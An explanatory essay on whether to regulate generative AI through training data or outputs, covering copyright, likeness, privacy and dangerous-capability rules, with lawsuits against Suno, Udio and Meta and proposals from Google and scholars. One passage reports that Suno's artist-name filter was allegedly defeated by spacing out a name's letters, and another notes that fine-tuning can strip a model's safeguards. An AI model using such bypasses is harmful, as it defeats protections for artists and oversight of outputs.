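# Regulating AI training data versus regulating AI outputs: copyright, likeness, privacy and dangerous capabilities

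## How a generative model is built and used, and where rules can apply

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, music, video or code on request. Developers train them by showing a program an enormous number of existing works and gradually adjusting it until it can produce similar material. Much of the training material comes from the open internet, and many of the people who made it never agreed to this use. Users may ask a finished model for a birthday poem or a summary of a contract, but also for a new track in a living singer's voice, a stranger's home address, or instructions for growing a pathogen.

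Legislators, courts and AI companies can place controls on a model's training data or on its outputs. An *input-side control* governs which data a developer may collect or use for training, for example through a consent requirement or a licence. An *output-side control* governs what a model may generate, or how people may mark, use and remove the results. People disagree about which side rules should target, and much of the disagreement depends on how developers build models and who holds the evidence at each step.

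### Four domains and the harms behind them

Copyright law deals with copying and the market losses it causes. The owner of a song, book or photograph has the exclusive right to reproduce, distribute, perform, display and adapt it. The main American defence is fair use, which lets a court excuse unlicensed copying after weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

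Likeness rules deal with impersonation. In the United States they are mostly state laws on the "right of publicity", which let people object when a business exploits their name, voice or face without permission. Generative models worsen the problem because they can very cheaply produce a digital replica, a realistic imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance.

Privacy law deals with the exposure and misuse of personal facts. European data protection law requires a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest, for any processing of personal data. American law is patchier. Plaintiffs now use one state statute, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, against AI developers. It prohibits companies from collecting biometric identifiers without written permission, as Bloomberg Law explained in *Udio AI Music Service Sued Over Copyright, Biometric Claims* (2025).

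Rules on dangerous capabilities cover models that could help people cause mass harm, such as by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Usually no owner or victim can sue before the harm happens, so prevention falls to governments and developers. Legislators have tied several of the developers' duties to the scale of training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*).

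### The stages in order

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, treat a generative system as the product of a supply chain in which different organisations often run different stages. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) add, in *The Files are in the Computer*, that breaking the process down this way brings out all the points at which companies and users make choices with legal consequences. The main stages, and the controls available at each, are these:

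| Stage | Control that can apply | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Consent, licences, opt-outs, blocks on web crawlers | Rights holders, website owners, privacy regulators, courts |
| Curating data | Filtering out unlicensed, private or hazardous material; records of sources | The developer; regulators with power to demand the records |
| Pretraining | Duties that begin above a threshold of computing power | Governments, with help from the companies that rent out computing power |
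| Fine-tuning | Limits on the added data; training the model to refuse | Whoever does the fine-tuning, or the platform that offers it |
| Release | The choice between hosting a model and publishing it; licence conditions | The developer; regulators |
| Prompting | Checks on what users type or upload; usage terms | The operator of a hosted service |
| Generation | Filters on results | The operator, sometimes under a court order |
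| Distribution | Watermarks, removal, lawsuits over the result | Online platforms, courts, the person harmed |

Suppose a singer records a song for a record label. The label owns the recording, a songwriter or publisher may own the words and melody, and the singer keeps whatever rights she has in her name and voice.

**Collecting.** Developers send crawlers across the web, download ready-made databases, rip files from YouTube, copy books from pirate libraries and license material from publishers, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Suno, whose service generates songs from short written requests, again admitted in court on October 20, 2026 that it took training audio from YouTube, and acknowledged that it trained its models on millions of recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

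The copyright question about the song arises when developers build the training dataset. The Copyright Office concluded that this clearly involves the owner's right of reproduction, because developers download each work, move it between storage systems and convert it to other formats, making another copy at every step. The label can sue over those copies. When the major labels first sued Suno and a rival service, Udio, they sued only over sound recordings. The law firm Manatt observed in *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* that the labels brought no claim over the singers' voices and did not focus on the compositions.

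A licence settles the copyright question for the works it covers. Suno now trains on music licensed from Warner Music Group, after the two companies settled (Boisvert, 2026, *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*). Sony Music and UMG allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train its latest models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

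**Curating.** Developers filter out unwanted data, strip clutter from the rest and combine several collections into one. They may discard duplicates, pornography or low-quality files. They may also drop hazardous material such as virology papers, though experiments are needed to show whether this keeps the corresponding ability out of the model. Cleaning sometimes removes the name of a work's author or owner, which makes our singer's song harder to trace later. Curation often happens outside the company that trains the model. LAION, a non-profit, published a dataset of image captions and web links, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion then downloaded the pictures from those links.

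**Pretraining.** A model begins as a large set of numbers with random values, called parameters or "weights". Software gives the model an example, compares its result with the expected one and adjusts the numbers so that the next result is slightly closer. For a text model, the task is usually to predict the next word: after "In the summer, I like to go to the", the expected word might be "beach". Repeated over a vast dataset, these small corrections produce most of a model's abilities. Training BLOOM, a 2022 text model with 176 billion parameters, occupied 384 specialised chips for three and a half months. The need for so much equipment is one reason governments have found training runs convenient to regulate.

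Pretraining involves further copying of the song. Developers move the dataset to fast storage and reproduce portions of each work as the program processes them in batches. The weights may also hold a copy if the model has memorised the song closely enough to reproduce it. Suno defends its collecting and training as fair use. On October 30, 2026, it asked for a pause in the labels' second suit until the court decides that issue in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

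Privacy questions also arise at this stage. A recording of a person singing contains measurable features of her voice, and musicians in Illinois allege that AI companies extracted and kept these "voiceprints" without consent. ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* lists Suno, Udio's developer and Google among the defendants, and quotes law professor Matthew Kugler, who thinks these claims could avoid the fair-use defence. The claim does not require anyone to hear an imitation, or the recording to be music. Journalists and podcasters sued the chipmaker Nvidia on the same theory in May 2026 over voices in publicly available recordings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026).

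**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer might use scientific papers to make a general model better at chemistry. A hobbyist might use one singer's albums, so our song can enter at this stage even if the original developer left it out. The person doing the fine-tuning may have no connection with the original developer. LMSYS, a research group, fine-tuned Meta's Llama model on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT and published the result as Vicuna, which others could then modify again.

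Companies also use this stage to shape the model's behaviour. People rate its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rated answers more likely. This can teach the model to refuse requests to imitate a singer's voice or provide a nerve agent recipe. Although it happens during training, it is an output-side control because its purpose is to limit what the model generates.

### Hosted and open-weight models

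When a developer releases a model, the choice between hosting it and publishing its weights determines most of what anyone can enforce afterwards. A hosted model stays on its operator's servers. Users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the operator can add hidden instructions to their requests, block requests or results, keep logs and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. People who download it need not install a filter, and the developer does not see their requests or the results.

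Some companies offer a model both through their own service and as a download. Stability AI has done this with Stable Diffusion, so the same underlying model could run with a filter in one place and without one in another. Publishing a model is also hard to reverse. Meta at first gave Llama's parameters only to people who applied for them, but somebody soon leaked the files on the message board 4chan. The Copyright Office reported that by May 2025 people were downloading one version of Llama 3 more than six million times a month.

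Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the point of use, and found that major commercial providers already have the technical basis for fifteen of them in production. That assessment assumes a cooperative operator and users of low or moderate skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove its internal safeguards, although checks on the platform around it may survive.

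A rule on the outputs of a hosted model clearly applies to whoever hosts it. With an open-weight model, the developer can reliably limit outputs only before releasing the weights. This difference matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a single determined user may be enough to cause the harm.

### Material that enters at the prompt

A prompt is the request a user gives the model. It can include an entire novel, a photograph of a colleague with a request for a new picture of her, or a short clip of someone speaking. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software also finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The operator may have copied those documents into its own database in advance, or the system may pull them from a search engine when the user asks the question. The Copyright Office found that both methods involve reproducing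 copyrighted works.

The material a model is given when it is used need not have been in its training data. A developer could train only on licensed and consented material and still run a service that summarises an unlicensed article or animates a stranger's photograph. Rules about training do not cover those uses, so controlling them depends on the operator's checks on uploads and outputs. Prompts may become training data, though, if operators store them and use them to train a later model.

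Our singer could face this problem too. Suno lets paying subscribers save a voice and use it again with new lyrics, and it asks anyone who uploads a voice sample to consent to the processing of voice data. A user who uploads a sample of her voice can hardly give that consent on her behalf.

### Generation and distribution

A generated song raises the voice question when it sounds like a particular singer. In August 2026 the songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno over its responses to artists' names. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that typing only "buddy guy" produced a blues track with vocals evoking Buddy Guy's. Suno says that it blocks artists' names in prompts and does not use them as a category of training metadata. The musicians reply that the filter is easy to defeat. They say the service replaced "taylor swift" with a list of genres but accepted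 the same name with a space between each letter. The musicians' lawyers selected these demonstrations, and no court has yet tested them.

The Isbell suit against Suno contains no copyright claim. The plaintiffs argue that the right to an identity belongs to the performer, regardless of who owns the recording. They also argue that the wrong began in training, when Suno allegedly built their identities into the model, so even a perfect filter on outputs would not prevent it. Klein (2026) reported in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* that by early November 2026 Suno had asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech.

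The claims an artist can bring depend on which rights she owns. A singer signed to a label may have only voice and privacy claims, while an independent artist can also have a copyright claim. The *Woulard v. Udio Complaint* (2025) accordingly combines copyright, biometric privacy and publicity claims. Independent artists have brought the same claims against Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Udio face another lawsuit from indie artists over AI training*.

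The next stage is distribution. The user posts the track to a streaming service, where listeners may take it for the singer's own work. The tools at this stage are watermarks (signals in generated content that software can later detect), removal by the platform, and a lawsuit against whoever posted the track. If the track closely resembles the original recording, the label may have a new copyright claim.

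### What makes a rule enforceable

A rule is enforceable only when someone can detect a breach, attribute it to a person or company within reach of a court or regulator, and obtain a remedy.

Breaches are hard to detect when the evidence is on a company's own machines, where a record label, for example, cannot check the training data for its songs. In *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, Zachary Cooper, Bertin Martens and colleagues (2025) identify secrecy about training data as an obstacle to enforcing intellectual property rights, and cite an audit in which about 65% of datasets had missing, incorrect or ambiguous licence information. An imitation on a public streaming service is much easier to notice, though one made at home on an open-weight model may never be discovered.

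Responsibility for what a model generates is hard to assign because many people contribute to it, which computer scientists call the problem of many hands. One group gathers the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it, and a user types the request. Even with a single hosted service, it is debatable whether the user or the service is responsible for a result. The user could be in charge, with the service responding as passively as a web host. The service could instead be the active party, with the user more like someone who unknowingly buys a pirated book. Or the two could be working together, like a patron and the painter he pays for a copy. Lee and colleagues argue that no single description fits every case. The Isbell plaintiffs have tried to avoid the problem by basing their case on how Suno designed its service, not on anything a user did.

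The right remedy depends on the harm. Money can compensate a record label for lost licence fees, and a court can order a hosted service to change its filters, but neither removes a voice model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. When a model helps someone make a weapon, compensation afterwards is nearly meaningless, so controls on that kind of help have to work before anyone acts on the output.

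## The case for regulating outputs and leaving training alone

Supporters of this view think developers should be free to train on publicly available material, and that the law should apply when a model's outputs harm someone. AI companies have a commercial interest in this view, but legal scholars developed most of it before ChatGPT existed, in arguments about search engines and plagiarism detectors.

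### What Google proposes

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published on June 25, 2026, gives an unusually complete version of this argument. For everyday AI products, Google wants the US government to "address outputs, not inputs" and to concentrate on specific harms. It reasons that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it, so lawmakers can mostly apply existing laws and amend some of them.

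On copyright, Google argues that training on public web data should remain fair use in the United States and fall under text-and-data-mining exceptions elsewhere (statutory permissions to copy works for automated analysis). Courts would decide whether a particular image or passage copies an existing work, whatever tool produced it. Developers would filter out reproductions of training material, and owners would report any that got through for platforms to remove. Google does not want filters to decide whether a result is "too similar" to an earlier work, because it considers that judgement subjective.

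On likeness, Google supports a national standard against unauthorised digital replicas. In a speech in Singapore, *Google at the Global Forum on Intellectual Property* (2026), its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, explained that this calls for a separate law because copyright protects creative works, while laws against misused images and fake endorsements are a better fit for personal identity. Google also wants Congress to require watermarks and tamper-resistant metadata on generated media. Its privacy proposals build on existing law and encourage tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. These proposals mainly concern people who use AI products and include nothing specific for people whose details a crawler collected from a web page.

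The copyright proposal includes one control on training data. Google says responsible developers should let website owners opt out of training through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. In Singapore, Walker went a little further and described a "machine-readable right to opt-out" as part of a balanced legal regime.

### Copying that nobody reads

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has argued since 2009 that copyright law should generally permit "non-expressive use", meaning copying that does not communicate an author's original expression to a new audience. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. If software copies a book to count its words and nobody reads the copy, the author loses nothing that copyright is meant to protect.

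American case law gives him a good deal of support. As Sag (2024) recounts in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, courts allowed a games company to copy Sega's code to make compatible games, a plagiarism-detection service to store students' essays, and Google to scan millions of library books for a searchable index. The media-monitoring service TVEyes lost because it let customers watch ten-minute clips of Fox News, long enough to replace the broadcasts, rather than because it copied the programmes. Fox did not contest on appeal a ruling that copying them for search was fair.

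Sag thinks that carefully trained generative models should usually be classed with search engines. He compared a random set of coffee-cup pictures from Stable Diffusion's training data with a cup the model had generated. The generated cup was white and round with one handle, like many of the others, but he could find no picture that it closely resembled. This single comparison by eye cannot show how often models reproduce their training images, which Sag accepts they sometimes do.

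In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2021) focus instead on what the copier wants from the work. A self-driving car's software needs photographs of stop signs to learn to recognise them, and the photographer's choice of lighting doesn't matter. They would presume such copying fair. They are less sure about a system trained to write songs in Ariana Grande's style, since it uses her expression and may compete with her. Today's disputes are mostly about systems that generate creative work in this way, so the stop-sign example helps developers less than it did in 2021. Sag's test suits these systems better because it depends on whether the original expression reaches an audience.

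The Grande example also shows why these scholars dislike rules on datasets. A ban on training would stop developers from using her recordings to imitate her, but also from using them to detect songs that infringe her copyright, a use Lemley and Casey point out.

Walker claimed in Singapore that copyright "has always focused on outputs, not inputs", but the scholars do not go that far. Sag, like the Copyright Office, accepts that storing training data triggers the reproduction right, and Lemley and Casey say that copying can infringe even if the copy never leaves the machine. All three scholars argue that fair use should excuse the copying. If a court rejects that defence, the developer has infringed even if its model has generated nothing.

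### One near-copy among a million photographs

Suppose a developer trains an image generator on a million photographs, each by a different person, and a user who asks for a lighthouse at dusk gets a near copy of one of them. Getty Images included a similar pair of images in its complaint against Stability AI, though Sag notes that careful prompting may explain the resemblance. He reports that memorisation is more likely when a work's caption is unusual, when the model is large relative to its training data, and when that data contains many duplicates of the work, so the lighthouse photograph had probably appeared on many websites.

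Under an output rule, the lighthouse photographer can demand that a website take the image down, and she may have a claim against the user or the model's operator. Sag would make operators liable only for copies that the user did not knowingly provoke, or that were highly foreseeable and easy to prevent. The other 999,999 photographers have no claim. Supporters of output rules think this is right because nobody has seen those photographers' work in the model's output.

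Even the lighthouse picture is only partly protected. Walker said Google's filters help prevent models from "exactly replicating" training material. If the model shifted the lighthouse to the left and changed the clouds, an exact-match filter could miss the copy, and the photographer would have to find it herself.

An output rule also ignores how the developer got the pictures. Sag is uneasy about this, and thinks developers who bypass paid access or disregard instructions to crawlers may weaken their fair-use defence. The rule also doesn't help a photographer who loses a commission because the client generated a lighthouse that resembles nobody's work. Sag considers that ordinary competition, which copyright law encourages. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). He adopted the idea of "indirect substitution" from Sag's article but rejected his conclusion on market harm,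 as Sag reports in *Copyright and AI Training*.

The line between regulating training and regulating outputs is not firm, because outputs can determine whether the training was lawful. Sag's defence does not cover a work that the model has memorised, so the lighthouse photographer could also challenge the copy made for training. In *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* (2026), Sag adds that judges in the AI training cases have treated safeguards against infringing outputs as relevant to fair use. A developer whose model produces too many copies could lose the defence, so in practice developers need to filter outputs.

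Sag expects filters to block some lawful expression too. He also thinks they could lead to payment, as they did with Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads to copyrighted works. YouTube has paid rights holders more than $12 billion through Content ID, and they have chosen to earn money from over 90% of claims instead of blocking the video. That money comes from identifiable uses of identifiable works, so a similar system for AI outputs would probably do little for the other 999,999 photographers.

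### Who could afford the licences

Licensing all training data would be extremely difficult. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Sag estimates would take the *New York Times* about 158,500 years to publish (*Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, a 2025 submission to the White House science office). Lemley and Casey note that most photographs carry no information about who owns them. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each registered work, so the theoretical maximum for a million registered photographs is $150 billion.

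They conclude that a licensing requirement would often prevent the use altogether, or limit it to companies such as Google and Facebook that had already collected data for other purposes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, makes the same argument in *Copyright Kills Competition* (2026). There is some evidence that richer companies have an advantage. ProMarket cites OpenAI's reported $250 million, five-year agreement with News Corp as a deal that smaller rivals could not match.

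The copyright blog Copyhype replies that licences are only one cost among many. Scraping and cleaning data is also expensive, and the largest firms are already ahead without a licensing rule. Free training data will not turn a start-up into a firm that can train frontier models at scale. Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State, told PYMNTS for *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* that only a handful of firms can do so, because they control computing power, data, cloud services and distribution.

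The competition argument is therefore strongest for smaller, specialised models and for works whose owners are scattered or unknown. It is weaker for recorded music, because a few companies hold much of the catalogue and Suno has already licensed some of it from Warner.

### Training in another country

A developer that faces strict rules in the United States could train its model abroad. Sag suggests Singapore, Israel and Japan. Japan's statute allows copying for training unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner. The developer could then serve American customers from servers in that country. It could also bring the model to the United States, because in his view a trained model is generally not a copy of its data. The United States would lose the industry with very little benefit to American authors.

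Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, agrees that copyright law leaves this gap, since each country's law normally covers only copying within its borders. Stability AI used this point against Getty in the English High Court, arguing that the processing behind its model took place outside the UK. But when he wrote, Rättzén had seen no developers relocate for this reason. Vasilis Douzenis of the consultancy Oxford Economics argues in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation* that copyright rules affect where companies invest. Walker has said that Google commissioned the firm's report on the subject.

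Governments can also attach conditions to the sale of a model. Rättzén explains that the EU's AI Act extends European copyright rules to training done abroad once the developer puts the model on the EU market. He worries that if many countries did this, developers would face conflicting demands over a single training run, and he considers regulating outputs as an alternative. Output rules are easier to apply across borders, at least for hosted models, because each country regulates what the service supplies to its own residents.

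A developer's threat to leave is also less credible as national rules converge, because it gains less by moving to a country with similar conditions. Sag and Yu (2025) found in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* that countries with different legal traditions were moving towards allowing unlicensed training in some circumstances but not all. The risk of relocation is a good reason for a country to avoid rules far stricter than its neighbours', but it does not show that every condition on training is futile.

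### The most capable models

Google does not apply its slogan to dangerous capabilities. The same paper proposes a separate "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) for the most advanced models, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency. Membership could at first depend on training that used 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A test of what models can do would later replace that figure.

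Each company would publish a safety framework covering risk thresholds, the security of its model's weights and its plans for serious incidents. Independent auditors would check every year whether the company had followed the framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would have to attest that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Google expects auditors to examine the models themselves later, once the organisation has agreed technical standards.

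These controls apply to a developer before the public receives any output. They don't regulate training data either, since Google does not ask companies to remove hazardous material from it. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Walker told Kevin Frazier that a model's capabilities should decide which regime applies, because smaller models are becoming more capable. That is sensible, but he is conceding that waiting for a harmful result is too risky for some models.

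### Who decides what counts as harm

In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gregory Gondwe (2026), who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, objects to this division itself. He says that Google assigns dramatic dangers to a new institution and leaves everything else to laws designed for a specific act, a clear victim and a responsible party. Many AI harms build up without any of these. For example, search engines and chatbots may summarise a local newspaper's reporting until its readers and advertisers leave, although no summary clearly copies an article. By the time anyone can see the pattern, he argues, the technology may be too embedded to challenge.

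Google's best reply is that its plan allows for new law. The paper says that the government can amend existing rules, and Walker told Frazier that those rules need updating. Google also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that governments can regulate a technology too early, before they understand it, or too late. It would prefer that governments wait for data before regulating.

Gondwe's newspaper example also supports training rules less than it might seem to. The newspaper loses readers when a chatbot answers their questions, often from articles it has just retrieved, so a training licence would not bring them back. Lawmakers could address that with a rule on outputs if they were willing to treat lost readership as a harm. Google has not proposed such a rule, though it says it is testing partnerships with websites whose content improves its answers.

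Google's answer on opt-outs is weaker. Gondwe points out that a large media company has lawyers and engineers to block crawlers and negotiate, while a freelance journalist or a small African publisher may never learn that a developer used their work. Because developers collect by default, the burden of finding out and refusing falls on the people least able to do it. The publishers' trade group Digital Content Next also objects to the principle of opting out. According to PYMNTS, it wrote to Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, that copyright "is not an opt-out regime".

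## The case for requiring consent before training

Digital Content Next's objection to opting out reflects a broader view that developers should get permission before training on anyone's work or personal data, and should treat silence as a refusal. Publishers, record companies, performers' unions and privacy groups hold versions of this view, and most of them want output rules as well. Complete Music Update (2026) reported that the music industry wants new protection against digital replicas but still insists on permission for training. These groups argue that output rules come too late and help too few of the people whose material was used to train the model.

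### The taking itself

The Copyright Alliance, an American group that lobbies for rights holders, sets out the copyright argument in its position paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper describes the reproduction right as "stand-alone", meaning that copying a work without permission or a valid defence violates it, whatever the model later generates. On this view, the lighthouse photographer and the other 999,999 photographers are in the same position, because the developer copied all of their pictures.

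The U.S. Copyright Office rejected developers' common argument that a model learns from books much as a person does. It reasoned that a student cannot justify copying every book in a library as education. People also keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training starts from perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed. American courts have disagreed about whether fair use excuses the copying.

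Privacy advocates make a similar argument about personal data. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, conflicts with the principles behind most privacy laws. Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her daughter's birthday on a public profile. A scraper takes it without telling her, for no stated purpose, and keeps it indefinitely. The website may have promised to share her data only with companies that sign a contract, but the scraper has not signed one.

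Scrapers usually answer that the person who posted a picture made it public. Solove and Hartzog think scrapers misunderstand what people expect when they post. They cite a 1989 case in which the US Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in the FBI's compiled criminal histories, even though anyone could have found the underlying records by searching courthouses and police stations. Scraping likewise makes scattered facts easy to collect, when the effort of finding them used to keep them obscure.

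European activists can argue for consent under existing law. In May 2025 noyb, a privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter over its plan to train on Facebook and Instagram users' data. Meta claimed a "legitimate interest" in using the data, which left users only a right to object. noyb argued that Meta should ask for opt-in consent instead.

### A flood of novels that copy nobody

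Market dilution is the loss that many cheap new substitutes together cause existing sellers by dividing buyers' spending among more products. Suppose Inés writes mysteries set on canal boats. Readers of the genre buy 100,000 ebooks a month, divided evenly among 1,000 titles, so her book sells 100 copies. People using a text generator then publish another 1,000 canal mysteries, none of which copies her plot, characters or sentences. If total sales stay the same and are still divided evenly, her book now sells 50 copies. Her income has halved, though each new novel reduced her monthly sales by an average of only one twentieth of a copy.

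Under rules on outputs, Inés has nobody to sue. Copyright does not protect genre or style, and even if it did, she would lose only a few cents from any single novel.

AI-generated mysteries could halve a mystery novelist's sales. A thousand new human novelists could do the same, and copyright law encourages that competition. But a novel takes a person months to write, so people stop entering a genre once they expect to earn too little from it. Someone who can generate a novel in an afternoon can keep publishing long after that point. Advocates of consent add that the software learned to write mysteries partly from books like hers, so the law should treat her lost sales as a reason against allowing the copying.

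The example assumes that readers treat the books as interchangeable and never buy more of them. An author with devoted fans would lose less. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for dilution in a real market. They randomly selected 14,419 self-published genre ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026, ran AI-detection software on each book's full text, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales records held by a large publisher. Books with more than 25% detected AI text made up 20% of the titles but earned only 11.3% of the revenue. Some sold very well, and the highest-earning one made $643,000.

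The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Both figures exaggerate the growth, because the sample includes only books published since 2023 and so starts almost empty. Comparing sales in the first 90 days after each book's release is more reliable. By that measure, revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres, even among books with no detected AI text. It rose 35% in the group covering fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This pattern is consistent with AI-generated books diluting the market, but the study is observational, and weaker demand or more human competition could also explain part of the fall.

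An earlier experiment tested whether copying particular authors' books helps a model compete with them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had writers from creative-writing programmes and AI models produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prominent authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with creative-writing training strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, the same group of readers had an estimated 74% chance of choosing the AI passage for style and 58% for quality. For general readers, the figures were 80% and 70%.

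Fine-tuning the model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. But the passages were much shorter than novels, and the human competitors were imitators, so the result does not show that readers would give up the original authors. Chakrabarty's team still argues in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) that authors with distinctive voices could face serious competition, which Judge Chhabria had thought unlikely in *Kadrey*.

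A consent rule would help Inés less than its supporters suggest. She could refuse to let anyone fine-tune a model on her books, but if enough other mystery writers sold licences, a developer could train on their work and still flood the market with AI-written mysteries. Paying those writers would make the AI-written books more expensive to produce, but Inés would still lose sales.

### Finding the source and undoing the training

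A claim over an output usually requires the victim to connect it to her own work. Millions of works shape the same parameters, so a reader of a generated chapter normally cannot tell which novels influenced it. In their book-market study, Chakrabarty and Liu searched for expressions that occur in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a 4.7-trillion-token snapshot of the internet. Among top-selling books, those with substantial AI text contained more of these expressions than those with no AI text. This is useful evidence about where the language comes from, but a shared phrase will rarely be enough to prove infringement.

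When developers scrape personal data, the people it describes receive no notice, so they do not know whom to ask for access or deletion. Solove and Hartzog conclude that the best time for the law to intervene is often when the data is scraped, before copies and uses multiply.

Objecting after training may achieve little. According to noyb, Meta said that users' right to object applied only before training started. Meta could also hardly recall its published Llama models after a user complained. noyb argued that if a court found the training unlawful and Meta had mixed European data with other data, the company would have to delete the entire model. Solove and Hartzog doubted that the US Federal Trade Commission would dare to impose that penalty on a product as popular as ChatGPT. A regulator faces much less pressure when it stops a company from building a dataset than when it orders a company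 to destroy a service that millions of people use.

Even removing copies from a dataset can be difficult. Common Crawl, whose archive many developers have used for training, agreed to remove *New York Times* articles, but *The Atlantic* later reported that they were still available. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading publishers and said that nobody had promised instant or complete removal (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

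### Something to bargain with

Supporters also want a consent requirement because a right to refuse lets rights holders charge for permission. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity made this argument in a 2025 court brief supporting Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up. Both Writers Guilds and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA signed the brief. Ross had asked for a licence to train on Thomson Reuters' legal summaries, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then obtained material derived from the summaries through an intermediary. If fair use excuses this, the coalition wrote, "No rational developer will pay for training rights".

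The argument from lost licence fees is partly circular, because developers need licences only if the law requires permission. But the potential loss does explain why unions care about the legal default. Websites used to let search engines crawl them in exchange for visitors. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) describes how the demand for training text ended that arrangement, leaving publishers with little to gain from allowing access.

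### What creative workers say

Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 creative workers for about an hour each to find out what they want. They asked about consent, credit and compensation, the "3 Cs" that campaigners often demand. Seven of the workers were artists or designers, six were writers and seven were programmers. Twelve worked for companies and eight freelanced. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, referrals and the freelancing site Fiverr.

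Almost all of the 20 people wanted developers to ask before training on their work. They also wanted to know how developers would use the work and how long they would keep it. All 20 wanted compensation, though many of the employees thought their salary covered training while they stayed in the job. These employees wanted extra payment if the company went on using their work after they left.

Some of them valued being credited, while others thought their names were too obscure to matter or that credit belonged to their employer. A few wanted to avoid being credited because they could not control what a model might make from their work. One designer in France said he would be furious if a far-right group generated images from his.

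The interviews also showed weaknesses in consent. A programmer who did not expect to be able to refuse his employer said, "they could do whatever they want with our code". Another was comfortable with training while the tools were weak, but would become more reluctant if they threatened his job prospects. One signature at the start of a contract would not account for such a change of mind. Several participants separated paid work from personal projects. The French designer did not much care about the use of paid work but strongly objected to anyone profiting from personal projects.

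The study had twenty participants, with an average age of about 29, so it cannot show how common these views are among creative workers. It is more useful for showing what a consent rule would have to cover. A rule that lets employers or publishers agree on a worker's behalf would leave many participants without a real choice.

### Costs, large firms and small payments

Lemley and Casey object that nobody could clear the rights to billions of works, but this is a problem only if a developer needs all of them. Under an opt-in rule, a developer could leave out an anonymous photograph instead of tracing its owner. noyb argued that Meta could learn European languages from the roughly 10% of its users who might agree. The group offered no experiment to support that figure, and the people who agree may differ from those who don't. Solove and Hartzog warn that if Europe blocked scraping and the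 United States allowed it, models would become skewed towards American data.

Cost is a separate difficulty. After Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, the Copyright Alliance's chief executive said this proved that AI companies can afford to compensate copyright owners. But the Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* explains that the settlement resolved claims over pirated downloads, after a ruling that the training itself was fair use. The sum therefore reflects the threat of damages for piracy more than the price of a training licence. At $3,000 each, a million books would cost $3 billion, which only the richest developers could pay.

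Solove and Hartzog share Lemley and Casey's worry about favouring companies that already hold large stores of data, and point out that several, including Google and X, have rewritten their policies to allow AI training. Lim, in *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, adds that a firm with exclusive rights to a large dataset can shut out its rivals. One possible answer he describes is for smaller companies to adapt open models such as DeepSeek's, which they can do without collecting vast datasets. This only moves the problem, because a consent rule would also apply to whoever trains the open model.

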